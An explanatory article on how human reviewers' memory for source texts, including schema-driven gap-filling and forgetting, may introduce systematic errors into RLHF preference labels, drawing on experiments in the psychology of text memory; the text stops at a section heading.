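# Human reviewers' memory errors as a source of noise in AI feedback

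## How human feedback is collected and where memory enters

Companies that build AI language models pay people to judge what the models write, and use these judgements to help train the models, test them and oversee their work. Many of the judgements depend on what a particular text contains, such as whether a summary matches its source document or whether an answer fits what the user wrote twenty messages earlier. Reviewers can check the text or rely on their memory of it, and memory for text goes wrong in ways that psychologists have studied for decades. How much this matters for AI depends on how people make the judgements and how developers use them.

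A *reviewer* (also called an annotator, labeler or rater) is a person who judges a model's output for training, evaluation or oversight. The *source* is the document, conversation or record that the output should be true to.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The best-known way of training on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In pre-training, a language model first learns statistical regularities from a very large body of text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that a model at this stage tends to reproduce the text's patterns, including harmful ones. RLHF then shifts the model towards outputs that people would probably prefer.

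Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Their procedure is old but shows the steps clearly:

1. For each post, the team gathered summaries from several models, along with the one that the post's author had written. Paid reviewers saw the summaries in pairs and picked the better of each pair. The published dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons.
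2. The team trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which summary the reviewers would pick. Given a post and a summary, it produces a single number.
3. The team adjusted the summarising model by reinforcement learning so that its summaries scored higher. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its starting point, where the reward model's scores would have meant little.

A *preference label* records which output a reviewer judged better. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the labels, but they depend on the labels just as much.

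Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes the usual commercial interface, in which the reviewer reads a conversation, sees two possible answers, and marks a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle. In longer conversations, developers normally collect a preference only on the last answer, so everything above it serves as the source. A developer typically buys the labels from a vendor, agrees on detailed instructions, and receives the data in weekly batches. A small contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000.

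This process records little of the reviewer's thinking. Developers usually reduce the marks on the scale to "chosen" and "rejected", and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a formula in which the reward model's training depends only on the difference between the scores it gives the two answers. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert points out that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, together with whatever the interface nudged the reviewer towards. The label doesn't show whether the reviewer reopened the source or guessed. The chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so a summary with a mistake in it can deserve to win.

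According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. It is therefore hard for outsiders to know how long reviewers at the large companies spend with a source, or whether it stays on their screen while they choose.

### Human feedback in 2026

People were once the only reliable source of preference labels, but AI raters now do much of this work. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI label costs less than a cent. AI-written examples have mostly replaced human-written ones for teaching models to follow instructions. Academic studies find that AI preference labels perform comparably to human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage. Some later studies got the best results by sending the hard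 cases to people and most of the rest to AI. Nobody has published the balance of human and AI labels used for the latest models.

The companies confirm that people are still involved but say little about what they do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) as tasks for people the company engages through outside platforms. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for later stages of training the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes work with experienced professionals to create data that represents real knowledge work, alongside synthetic data from the company's earlier models. It does not state whether the professionals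 also compare outputs.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where no automatic check can score an answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, such as "includes exactly five distinct artifacts", and an AI judge often does the scoring. Rubrics make the question more specific, but if a criterion concerns the content of a long document, a human grader still has to know what the document contained.

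Human labels keep some influence even where AI does most of the rating because, as Lambert notes, developers still need them to ground benchmarks and check AI judges. If people habitually miss a certain kind of mistake, an AI rater that also misses it will look accurate.

### Three ways to settle a claim about a source

Suppose a reviewer reads a forty-page report on a warehouse fire and then compares two summaries of it. According to the report, a cleaner noticed the smoke and raised the alarm. Summary A gets this right. Summary B is just as clear and complete, and its only error is that a security guard raises the alarm.

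The reviewer can look up the passage in the report, try to remember who it was, or go by plausibility. Going by plausibility requires no memory of the passage. For example, guards watch over warehouses at night, so a guard sounds right. It is hard for reviewers to tell whether they are remembering or going by plausibility, because a detail that fits can feel like one they have read.

Looking things up is the most dependable of these, but it takes longer when the source is longer. A reviewer can reread a Reddit post in a minute, but not a book. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated that each data point would cost more than 50 times as much if people had to read the whole book for every summary they wrote or judged. So they cut each book into sections, had a model summarise the sections and then summarise the summaries, and gave reviewers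 one step at a time to judge. This let reviewers supervise the training without reading entire books. It was an early attempt at *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily judge unaided. Looking things up becomes quick again because each step has a short source, although at the upper steps that source is itself a model's summary. Many sources are longer than a Reddit post but shorter than a book, and a reviewer can plausibly read one of these once and then be tempted not to go back to it.

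If a reviewer relies on memory, the format of the task affects which kind of memory they need. *Recall* means producing a detail without seeing it, such as who raised the alarm. *Recognition* means looking at a detail and deciding whether it was in the text. Checking the details in a summary is mostly recognition, because the reviewer can see them. A reviewer with both summaries on screen can choose between the cleaner and the guard, provided they notice that the summaries differ. A reviewer who sees only Summary B must either recognise that the guard is wrong or recall the cleaner unaided. If a summary left out the alarm altogether, the reviewer would have to recall it or look at the report again to catch the omission.

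It also matters whether the reviewer is checking *faithfulness*, which means that an output states only what its source supports, or *factuality*, which means that the output is true of the world. An output can have one without the other. If the investigators were wrong and a guard did raise the alarm, Summary B is factual but unfaithful. Stiennon and colleagues had reviewers rate summaries for faithfulness, which they called "accuracy" and defined as the degree to which the summary's statements were stated in the post. General knowledge can help a good deal in judging factuality, but it is a poor guide to faithfulness, because a report may record something unusual, and a reader who goes by what usually happens will then prefer the wrong summary.

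### Random error, systematic error and agreement

Developers can tolerate many reviewer mistakes as long as they are random. *Random error* varies in direction and averages out over many judgements, while *systematic error* favours one direction and remains however many judgements developers collect. Suppose 101 reviewers judge the two fire summaries independently. If each has a 60% chance of choosing the faithful one, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the guard's plausibility lowers that chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more reviewers will make a wrong majority even more likely.

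Some of the inconsistency in human labels looks like noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices first marked as only "slightly better" were inconsistent enough that the researchers left them out when they tested models. The title refers to the chatbot's memory, and the task was to state a personal preference, with no source to check. The sample is small, but it gives some idea of how easily a single preference label can change.

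Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates about AI raters, that human labels are "high-noise, low-bias" and AI labels the reverse. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give reasons to doubt that human labels are low-bias. They argue that disagreement is mainly random error only when reviewers understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. They grant that many RLHF tasks probably meet these conditions, especially where one answer is clearly better. But in two datasets of human ratings they found inconsistency that leaned in particular directions. Filtering out the most inconsistent reviewers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These were judgements about values, so the result is not direct evidence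 about memory, but it means we cannot assume that human error in these datasets cancels out.

The usual check on label quality is whether reviewers agree. *Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same answer. Stiennon and colleagues reported that their reviewers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, give or take 2 points, and that the researchers agreed with one another on 73%, give or take 4. Those figures sound respectable, but two people who toss coins over a pair of summaries will agree half the time. *Kappa* corrects for this:

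kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. With chance agreement at 50%, the 77% agreement rate gives a kappa of (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54, and the 73% rate gives 0.46.

The correction for chance agreement matters more when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers check summaries for faithfulness and each passes 90% of them. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 for summaries both pass, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for summaries both fail). If they agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

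Neither figure is calculated using the correct answer. If two reviewers both misremember the cleaner as a security guard, they still count as agreeing, and their agreement counts toward kappa in the same way as if both had remembered correctly.

### The argument in five premises

Putting these pieces together gives a worry about AI feedback that is simple to state and hard to test. There appears to be no published study that measures memory errors directly in working RLHF reviewers. The case has to rest partly on studies of annotation and fact-checking, and partly on inference from experiments in psychology, so it helps to split it into separate claims:

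1. Reviewers settle some judgements about a source from memory.
2. Memory for text loses detail, and readers fill the gaps from what they expect.
3. Models make errors of the kind that such memory misses.
4. Different reviewers misremember in the same direction, so agreement between them does not reveal the mistake.
5. Training on the resulting labels passes the mistake on to the model.

Any of these premises could fail while the others hold. Reviewers might look up nearly every point that matters, in which case weak memory would have little effect. Their memory might be good enough for the few minutes between reading a report and rating a summary. Models might mostly make obvious errors, such as an impossible date or a person who appears nowhere in the report, which a reader with a hazy memory could still catch. The fourth premise fails if one reviewer remembers a guard, another a neighbour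 and another the cleaner, because the drop in agreement would alert the developer. The fifth fails if a reward model fitted to many thousands of comparisons learns very little from the few in which a guard is substituted for a cleaner.

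## What readers remember of a text

People forget the exact wording of most sentences within a minute or so. They remember what the sentences stated for longer, and their general picture of the events for longer still. Forgetting the wording usually does little harm to a review, because a good summary uses different words anyway. But a reviewer who has forgotten part of what the source stated may be unable to tell a faithful summary from a merely plausible one.

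### Wording, stated meaning and situation

Psychologists commonly describe memory for text at three levels, which Graesser and Zwaan define as follows. The *surface code* is the exact wording and grammar, which readers mostly keep only for the clause they are reading. The *textbase* is what the text stated, without the exact wording, plus a few inferences the reader needed to connect one statement to the next. The *situation model* is the reader's idea of what the text is about, including its people and events, and draws on general knowledge as well as the text.

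Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, broke the meaning of a text into *propositions*, each consisting of a predicate and the things it applies to. "A cleaner noticed the smoke" and "The smoke was noticed by a cleaner" both express NOTICE(cleaner, smoke), while "A guard noticed the smoke" expresses a different proposition. In this model, a reader can work on only a few propositions at once and carries some forward to link with the next ones. The reader also condenses the text into its gist, which can mean dropping propositions that nothing later depends on, merging several into a more general one, or replacing a series of actions with the larger event they normally belong to, as when "paying" becomes part of "eating in a restaurant".

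A gist can be correct but too coarse for checking a summary. Someone reading the warehouse report might condense a paragraph about the cleaner into "somebody on the site raised the alarm". That is accurate, but it would also match a summary in which a guard raised the alarm. The reader is probably more likely to remember the cleaner if they need that detail to follow the rest of the report, for example because the investigators spend three pages on the cleaner's evidence. They can forget a cleaner who appears only once and still follow everything else.

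If the report's sentence is "A cleaner noticed the smoke and raised the alarm", a summary can depart from it at different levels:

| Sentence in the summary | Wording | Stated meaning | General situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaner noticed the smoke and raised the alarm | Same | Same | Same |
| The alarm came from a cleaner who had noticed smoke | Changed | Same | Same |
| A security guard noticed the smoke and raised the alarm | Changed | Changed | Same |
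| Nobody noticed the smoke until the roof fell in | Changed | Changed | Changed |

### How fast the wording goes

The best-known demonstration is the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs's 1967 experiment. Ninety-six people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each passage, they heard one test sentence and judged whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or changed. They also rated their confidence and classified any change as a change of meaning or form. Langston's *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 12* gives an example from a passage about telescopes: "He sent a letter about it to Galileo, the great Italian scientist." A change of form might put Galileo before the letter or make the sentence passive, while a change of meaning might make Galileo the sender.

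The test sentence came either immediately after the original or after another 80 or 160 syllables of the passage. Eighty syllables is roughly fifty words, or well under a minute of speech. With no delay, listeners were good at spotting every kind of change. After 80 syllables or more, they did little better than chance on changes of form but still did well on changes of meaning.

This is fairly encouraging for a faithfulness check, because listeners who had forgotten a sentence's structure still remembered its meaning, and swapping a cleaner for a guard changes the meaning. But that swap may be harder to notice than the one in the study, because people expect a guard to raise the alarm in a warehouse at night, while the listeners had no particular reason to expect Galileo to be the sender.

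Later work has also weakened the claim that people forget wording. Bordag, Opitz and Berulava's *Asymmetry in the retention of content and surface linguistic information during reading* (2025) cites a 2010 review which concluded that memory for wording lasts longer in natural settings than the early experiments suggested. In one of the studies it covered, people who had heard an ordinary university lecture recognised its exact sentences better than paraphrases. People also remember the wording of jokes and insults quite well.

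Bordag and her co-authors tracked the eye movements of 64 native and 64 fairly advanced non-native readers of German. The participants read short stories, then looked at pictures and sentences that either matched the story or altered it. The researchers treated longer looks at an altered version as a sign that a participant remembered the original. Native readers reacted more to changed content, and non-native readers to changed wording. A reviewer who works in a second language may therefore remember the source's wording when judging faithfulness requires remembering its content.

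### Recognition over four days

Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, followed all three levels over several days, using an experiment by one of the co-authors, Susan Zimny. Zimny wrote 18 texts of 150 to 200 words about familiar sequences of events, such as going to the movies, and mixed in some details that nobody could predict, like a girlfriend's dress with pink polka dots. Each text came with five test sentences:

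- an *old* sentence, exactly as it stood in the text;
- a *paraphrase*, with a single word or the word order changed;
- an *inference*, which the text did not state but which readers reliably draw from it;
- a new sentence that suited the topic;
- a new sentence that had nothing to do with the topic.

Zimny also wrote three versions of each text, so that a given sentence was old for some readers and a paraphrase or an inference for others. This kept an unusually memorable sentence from skewing the results for one type. One group took the test straight after reading each text, and the other three took it after 40 minutes, two days or four days. Readers answered "yes" if they thought they had seen the sentence before.

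An old sentence and its paraphrase differ only in wording, so a reader who accepts the old sentence more readily must remember some of the wording. Zimny's readers did this only on the immediate test, and the difference was gone forty minutes later. A paraphrase restates something in the text, while an inference adds something the text didn't state. Readers told these apart well at first and less well over time, though still to some extent after four days. An inference also fits the situation the text describes, unlike a new sentence that merely shares its topic, and readers told these apart as well after four days as they had at the start.

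The readers also became more willing to say they had seen a sentence. On the immediate test they required strong evidence, but after four days they accepted much weaker evidence.

Demaree, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Video, text, and memory*, tested the same three levels with 649 students, either immediately, after a day or after a week. Memory for wording was poor from the start. Memory for what the text stated fell within a day and fell further within a week. Memory for the events, the situation model, showed no measurable drop after a day but had declined after a week. Over the week, students became less likely to accept original sentences and paraphrases, while their acceptance of inferences showed no reliable change. The gap in acceptance between what the text stated and what it only suggested therefore narrowed with time. Each text came with a two-minute video showing an earlier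 part of the same story, which may have interfered with the students' memory for the text.

### How a match becomes a yes or a no

Kintsch and his co-authors built a model of how readers arrive at these answers. They worked it through for a tiny text, in which Nick decides to go to the movies and looks at the newspaper to see what is playing:

1. Reading the text builds a network. Nick's two sentences produce 38 elements, including words and phrases, propositions, and parts of a familiar going-to-the-movies routine. Links within the wording and the textbase are strong but reach only immediate neighbours. Links within the situation model reach further.
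2. Activation spreads along the links until it settles. Well-connected elements end up with the most, and those in the situation model do best.
3. The reader takes in the test sentence and connects it to the same network. Parts that match the text use elements that are already there, and the model adds new elements for the rest.
4. The activation of all the elements in the test sentence adds up to a single number, its *familiarity*.
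5. The reader compares this number with a threshold. The further familiarity rises above the threshold, the more likely a yes.

The model gives these values for a test straight after reading:

| Test sentence | Type | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| He looked at the newspaper | Old | 347 |
| Nick studied the newspaper | Paraphrase | 300 |
| Nick wanted to see a film | Inference | 256 |
| Nick bought the newspaper | Inference | 228 |
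| Nick went swimming | New | 153 |

If the threshold were a simple cut-off at 320, the reader would accept only the old sentence. At 280, the reader would also accept the paraphrase, and at 240, the idea that Nick wanted to see a film as well. The text never states that idea, but it fits the routine of going to the movies so closely that it gets a higher value than "Nick bought the newspaper", which shares more words with the original. To simulate forgetting, the researchers weakened the links in the wording most, those in the textbase less, and those in the situation model not at all. The values for true and false sentences then move closer together, and the threshold also falls.

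In this model, the reader compares a test sentence with the whole remembered text, not just with the one sentence it should match. A false sentence can therefore seem familiar because it resembles the rest of the text. "A security guard noticed the smoke and raised the alarm" would match the smoke, the alarm and the general course of a warehouse fire, even though the text had a cleaner instead of a guard. One wrong noun in an otherwise accurate sentence might not make it much less familiar.

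The model fits Zimny's results closely, but Kintsch's team acknowledge that this is limited evidence. They set many of the model's numbers by trial and error, and used a few hand-picked sentences to stand in for averages over 18 texts. They also warn that inferences are not all alike. An inference can be almost certainly true and still not feel like something one has read. We can be surer that Nick wore pants than that he bought the newspaper, yet in the model "Nick wore pants" is no more familiar than "Nick went swimming", because clothes play no part in the movie routine.

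In a second experiment, 39 people studied short texts about the programming language LISP, then judged whether sentences were true, answering repeatedly as they had more time to think. About half had programmed before, in another language. Given enough time, both groups accepted 93% to 94% of the sentences taken word for word from the text. With correct inferences, the novices tended to say yes early and then grew less sure, while the experienced programmers were less likely to say yes at first and more likely to by the end. The researchers propose that overlap with the text's words and statements affects judgments quickly, while the situation model takes longer to contribute. If so, a reviewer in a hurry or outside their own field would rely more on whether the words look familiar.

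### Separating memory from willingness to say yes

A *hit* is a yes to a sentence that was in the text, and a *false alarm* is a yes to one that was not. *Sensitivity* is how well a reader tells the two apart, while the *response threshold* is how much familiarity the reader demands before saying yes. The hit rate alone mixes these up, since someone who says yes to everything gets every hit. The usual measure of sensitivity is

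d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, counted in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the reader cannot tell the sentences apart at all.

In the 2026 experiment, students accepted 54% of the original sentences from emotionally neutral texts and 40% of the inferences, averaged over the three delays. The z values are 0.10 and −0.25, which gives a d′ of 0.35. For emotional texts, the rates were 58% and 42%, with a d′ of 0.40. Hits rose by four points, but false alarms also rose, so part of the apparent gain in memory was a greater readiness to say yes.

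The threshold matters less when a reviewer sees two summaries side by side, because they can pick whichever feels more familiar. Under the standard assumptions, the chance of picking correctly is the share of a normal curve that lies below d′/√2, so a d′ of 0.35 gives about 60%. Demaree and colleagues also calculated how well each person could tell paraphrases from inferences, which is closer to a reviewer's task because summaries rarely copy the source. For texts that came after the video, the average d′ was 0.53 (neutral) and 0.84 (emotional), which correspond to about 65% and 72% correct choices. A single reviewer with that sensitivity would do much better than guessing but still often be wrong. These figures are only a rough guide to the fire summaries, because the inferences in the experiment were compatible with the text, whereas the guard contradicts the source.

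False alarms can also make people's memory for main points look better than it is. In *Effects of sentence importance on text recall and recognition*, people read 500-word texts from which the researchers had removed one main sentence and one secondary sentence, and took a test eight minutes and seven days later. They falsely recognised the missing main sentences more often than the missing secondary ones. Once the researchers subtracted these false alarms, recognition was no better for main sentences than for secondary ones. So if a summary adds an obvious main point that the source left out, a reviewer may well remember reading it in the source.

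### Separate traces for gist and wording

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's *fuzzy-trace theory* explains many of the same findings differently. According to the theory, people store a *verbatim trace* of the exact words and a *gist trace* of the meaning at the same time, instead of first storing the words and then extracting the meaning. The verbatim trace becomes hard to retrieve sooner. Readers can use either trace to judge whether a sentence was in the text, so when they can't retrieve the verbatim trace, they can mistake a false detail that fits the gist for one they read.

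The two accounts differ most over near misses. In the familiarity model, remembering the sentence about the cleaner well makes the sentence about the guard *more* familiar, because the two overlap so much. In fuzzy-trace theory, a good verbatim memory can do the opposite, because the reviewer recalls the exact sentence about the cleaner and rejects the one about the guard. On this view, it matters a great deal whether anything in the summary prompts the reviewer to recall the original passage.

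*Effects of memory cue and interest in remembering and forgetting of gist* (2023) offers weak evidence for separate traces. Ten minutes after the original experience, people scored 0.82 for gist and 0.62 for details. They forgot gist more slowly when prompted with gist, and details more slowly when prompted with a detail, but both differences were only just statistically significant. *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall* reports three experiments in which people heard two short passages and retold them immediately and again up to a month later. They lost minor details faster than main events, which either theory can explain. Some researchers doubt that the levels fade at different rates and argue that a single rate of forgetting is enough. If so, wording may disappear first because it starts out weaker.

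### After a minute, an hour or a day

A reviewer can begin to forget a passage as soon as they have read it, before they finish the document. Someone who spends an hour on the forty-page fire report will have read its opening most of an hour before they reach the last page.

After a minute, a reviewer should notice if a summary has reversed who did what. They also have a good chance of noticing if it has changed the cleaner to a guard, provided they took in the cleaner when they read the text. They will often miss a harmless rewording.

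An hour after reading a report on a fire, reviewers can no longer vouch for a quotation from it. They may also be unsure whether it said that faulty wiring caused the fire or "probably" caused it, a one-word difference that changes the claim. There is a real risk that they will misremember the guard. They should still recognize that a summary is wrong if it says nobody noticed the smoke.

After a day, the reviewer still remembers roughly what happened in the fire and will object to a summary that tells a different story. Whether they object to the guard depends on how much the cleaner mattered to the story. They will probably accept a doubtful sentence more readily than they would have the day before.

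These are extrapolations, and no general law of forgetting can supply percentages for them. Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024), in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, compared how well five mathematical curves fit 916 sets of data on how much people remember over time. Several of the curves fit well, and in a substantial share of the data, memory held steady or even improved.

The texts in most of these experiments were also far shorter than the documents reviewers may have to check. *Prior knowledge in recalling arguments in bioethical dilemmas* (2015) hints at how much readers remember of a longer text. Students read 1,455 words containing 16 arguments about prenatal diagnosis. They recalled an average of 2.5 arguments after one week and 1.7 after twelve weeks. Recall is harder than recognition, but reviewers need it to catch omissions.

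Unlike Zimny's readers, reviewers have a summary to check and a reason to study the text as evidence, but it is hard to say how much this helps them remember it. Experimenters have improved memory for wording by changing what they ask people to do with a text, but in at least one such experiment memory for the content stayed the same. Knowing that they will have to rate might make reviewers read more closely, or less closely if they expect to have the source open when they rate.

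## How expectations fill gaps in memory, and how often

When readers forget a detail, they often fill the gap with what usually happens. Most people expect a warehouse fire to involve a guard on the premises, a call to the fire brigade and engines arriving with their sirens on. A *schema* is this kind of general knowledge about what a type of event, object or story is usually like. In *The Nature and Functions of Schemes*, Brewer and Nakamura (1984) class schemas as higher-order cognitive structures, which organise many separate facts into a pattern. *Reconstruction* is remembering that combines what is left in memory with what a schema suggests.

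A schema can distort memory in several ways. A reader may *omit* a detail that does not fit, such as the cleaner staying late to feed a stray cat. They may *alter* a detail to make it more typical, remembering the cleaner as a guard. Or they may *add* something the report never mentioned, such as the sirens.

Each of these errors affects a faithfulness check differently. A reviewer who has forgotten the cat will not notice when a summary omits it, and may suspect it was invented when a summary includes it. A reviewer who remembers the cleaner as a guard will mark down a summary that correctly mentions a cleaner. A reviewer who falsely remembers sirens will let an invented sentence about them pass.

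### Bartlett's "War of the Ghosts"

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made memory reconstruction famous with experiments published in 1932. In the best known, people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story from outside their own culture, and then wrote it down from memory on several occasions. According to *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* (Alaoui-Soce and Tamir, 2026), Bartlett's participants deleted elements that did not fit their schemas, changed the order of events, and added causal connections they felt were missing.

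Later psychologists often criticised these experiments as loosely run, and several attempts at partial replication failed. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, therefore followed the original procedure closely. Their participants recalled the story 15 minutes after studying it and again a week later. After six months, the researchers tested as many of them as they could reach. People forgot much of the story, and the distorted share of their accounts grew with the delay. At long delays they also added statements that had no counterpart in the original.

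The proportion of distortion can grow without people inventing anything new, if they forget accurate details and keep an early distortion. The imported statements are better evidence that people were filling gaps.

Bartlett also ran experiments in which each person passed a story to the next. *Bartlett revisited* compared this procedure with repeated recall by one person, using lists of words. Recall of the original words held steady when one person repeated the task, but fell markedly along a chain of people. The distortion of a story passed along a chain is therefore a poor guide to how much one reviewer will forget.

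Alaoui-Soce and Tamir updated the method with online participants, who retold a 758-word story on five consecutive days. The story followed the plot of Cinderella but was about a high-school student trying to win a science fair. In one study, some of the 56 participants read the sentences in order and the rest read them shuffled. From the first day, the retellings by people who had read the shuffled version were closer to the ordered version, which they had never seen, than to the one they had read.

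In another study, 55 people read either the Cinderella version or an equally coherent story with similar events and a less familiar plot. Retellings of the familiar story stayed closer to the original, scoring 0.23 against 0.16 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. By the fifth day they were also more like one another. A familiar plot therefore helps memory when the source follows it, but readers may correct a source that departs from the usual order without noticing they have done so. The measure compares whole sentences and their order, so replacing a cleaner with a guard would probably barely change the score.

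### Actions that the story left out

Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, looked at smaller additions. They studied *scripts*, their term for schemas of routines such as eating in a restaurant or visiting a dentist. People's scripts were remarkably similar. When 33 students each listed what people do in a restaurant, only four of the 730 actions they mentioned were unique to one student.

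For the main experiments, the researchers wrote stories of about eight lines that left out many steps of a routine. In one, John checks in with the doctor's receptionist and looks through some magazines, but the story never mentions his arrival. Students read only one story about some routines and, for others, two or three related stories, such as John's visit to the doctor, Bill's to the dentist and Harry's to the chiropractor.

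Eighteen students read 18 of these stories and, after 20 minutes on another task, had one minute to write down each one. They were asked to be accurate and to give the gist where they had forgotten the wording. Another 45 students read the stories and, about half an hour later, rated each test sentence from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). The false sentences typically paired a character with somebody else's action rather than describing something absurd.

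| Stories read about the same routine | Unstated actions, as a share of all actions recalled | Rating of stated actions | Rating of unstated actions | Rating of false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 19% | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| Two | 31% | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| Three | 28% | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

The students could still tell stated actions from unstated ones. But when they had read only one story about a routine, they rated its unstated actions close to the midpoint of the scale, far higher than they rated false sentences. When they had read two or three stories about it, they leaned towards thinking they had read the unstated actions.

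Some of these errors are harmless. Anyone who leaves a dentist's office must have arrived there, so a summary that mentions the arrival doesn't mislead anyone. Other errors add something the reader could not deduce. Reading that a hygienist had x-rayed Bill's teeth made students more willing to accept that a nurse had checked John's blood pressure, although the two actions share little except their place in the routine. Ratings for such sentences rose from 2.73 to 4.73 when students had read related stories. The researchers had not balanced their materials for this comparison, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

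To explain the results, Bower and colleagues proposed that a reader stores the statements in a story and also activates the matching steps in their general knowledge of the routine. Reading about a routine weakly activates its unstated steps too. When a test sentence comes up, the reader goes through these stages:

1. They compare it with the statements they still remember from that story. If one matches, they give a quick and confident yes.
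2. If nothing matches, they check whether the sentence belongs to the routine at all. If it doesn't, they give a confident no.
3. If it does belong, they go by how active that step is. A highly active step gets a yes, though a less confident one.

When people forget a statement, they make more decisions at the third stage, where related stories can mislead them by activating the same steps. This could affect a reviewer who checks similar documents in batches. If the reviewer has already read two fire reports that afternoon in which guards raised the alarm, a guard in the summary of a third may seem familiar because of the earlier reports.

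People may also remember less about familiar material. In *Mental Schemas Hamper Memory Storage of Goal-Irrelevant Information*, Sweegers, Coleman and colleagues (2015) had 48 people learn which of six homes went with each of 72 faces. Half the faces followed a rule, such as that stout people without hats belonged to the caravan. By the end of training, participants placed about 35 of the 36 rule-following faces correctly, compared with 28 of the other 36. But in a later surprise test, they recognised 46% of the rule-following faces and 60% of the others. The rule had let them do the task well without taking in each face. An experienced reviewer may similarly follow a fire report easily but remember little of what distinguishes it from the last one.

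### An empty bookshelf and a missing needle

People fill gaps in what they have seen as well as in what they have read. Brewer and Treyens (1981) removed the books from an office and tested people's memory for what was in it. Some people recalled seeing books there. *Recollections of things schematic* (2001) returned to this design, using a room that looked like a graduate student's office, and asked people whether they remembered seeing each object or just knew it had been there. People were especially likely to report remembering objects that were unusual for an office. But after 48 hours, they claimed far more often to remember objects that had not been in the room. A false detail can therefore come with the feeling of having seen it, so a reviewer who returns to a task two days later can't safely rely on that feeling.

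Roediger and McDermott (1995) produced similar errors with lists of words. People study about 15 words, such as "thread", "pin", "eye" and "sew", all associated with a word that is not on the list, in this case "needle". They then write down every word they remember and try not to guess. Across 108 published experiments and conditions of this kind, people recalled the missing word from 34% of lists on average, compared with 50% of the words they had studied. After a delay, recall of the studied words tends to fall faster than recall of the missing one.

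In these experiments, 89% of the words people wrote down were correct, even though they often recalled the missing word, because each list has many real words and only one obvious missing one. Someone who recalls half of a 15-word list gets 7.5 words right on average. They also write down the missing word on about a third of lists, which adds about 0.34 errors per list, and other wrong words add about 0.3. About 92% of the words they write down are therefore correct.

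The 89% is the closer comparison for a reviewer who retells the fire report, since most of what they remember will be right. The 34% is closer if they have to judge one sentence about a guard, because a guard is the kind of detail readers may add from expectation. Neither figure transfers directly, because ordinary documents do not suggest one missing detail as strongly as these lists do, and associations between words are simpler than expectations about events.

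### Errors that lean towards the usual

Mistakes that favour the expected answer would matter more to a developer than random ones. Xu and Huan (2026), in *Aging Weakens Memory for Schema-Deviant Objects*, used pictures to test for such mistakes. Participants saw part of an object, such as a pair of rabbit ears, and imagined the rest. They then saw the whole object for three seconds, which might be a rabbit, a magician's hat with rabbit ears, or a tiger with rabbit ears. In a test straight afterwards, they saw the ears again and, if they recognised them, chose which of the three objects they had seen.

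The table shows how often 26 younger adults (aged 18 to 26) and 29 older adults (59 to 75) chose each type of object after seeing one of the odd combinations. The figures are rounded.

| Object seen | Age group | Correct object | Usual object chosen by mistake | Other odd object chosen by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd but explicable (the hat) | Younger | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Odd but explicable (the hat) | Older | 84% | 14% | 2% |
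| Odd and hard to explain (the tiger) | Younger | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Odd and hard to explain (the tiger) | Older | 76% | 16% | 8% |

Most answers were right, and the younger group made few mistakes. But when people erred, they usually picked the ordinary rabbit. Among younger adults shown objects like the hat, the difference between the two kinds of mistake was too small to be statistically reliable. People were tested immediately on vivid pictures, so a reviewer trying to recall one clause from page 12 would probably do worse. A team's error rate might also depend on its reviewers' ages, but a test of 29 older people choosing between pictures isn't enough to predict by how much.

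Expectations can come from opinions as well as from knowledge of routines. In *False memories for true and false vaccination information* (2022), Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues showed 817 unvaccinated people an invented headline about COVID-19 vaccines, mixed with true headlines on other aspects of the pandemic, and asked whether they remembered the events. Among people with a definite view of the vaccines, 15.7% reported remembering the invented events when the headline suited that view, compared with 7.3% when it did not. Nobody could have read about these events before, because they had never happened. However, the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and their registered analysis found a reliable effect only for headlines favourable to vaccines.

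### Surprising details

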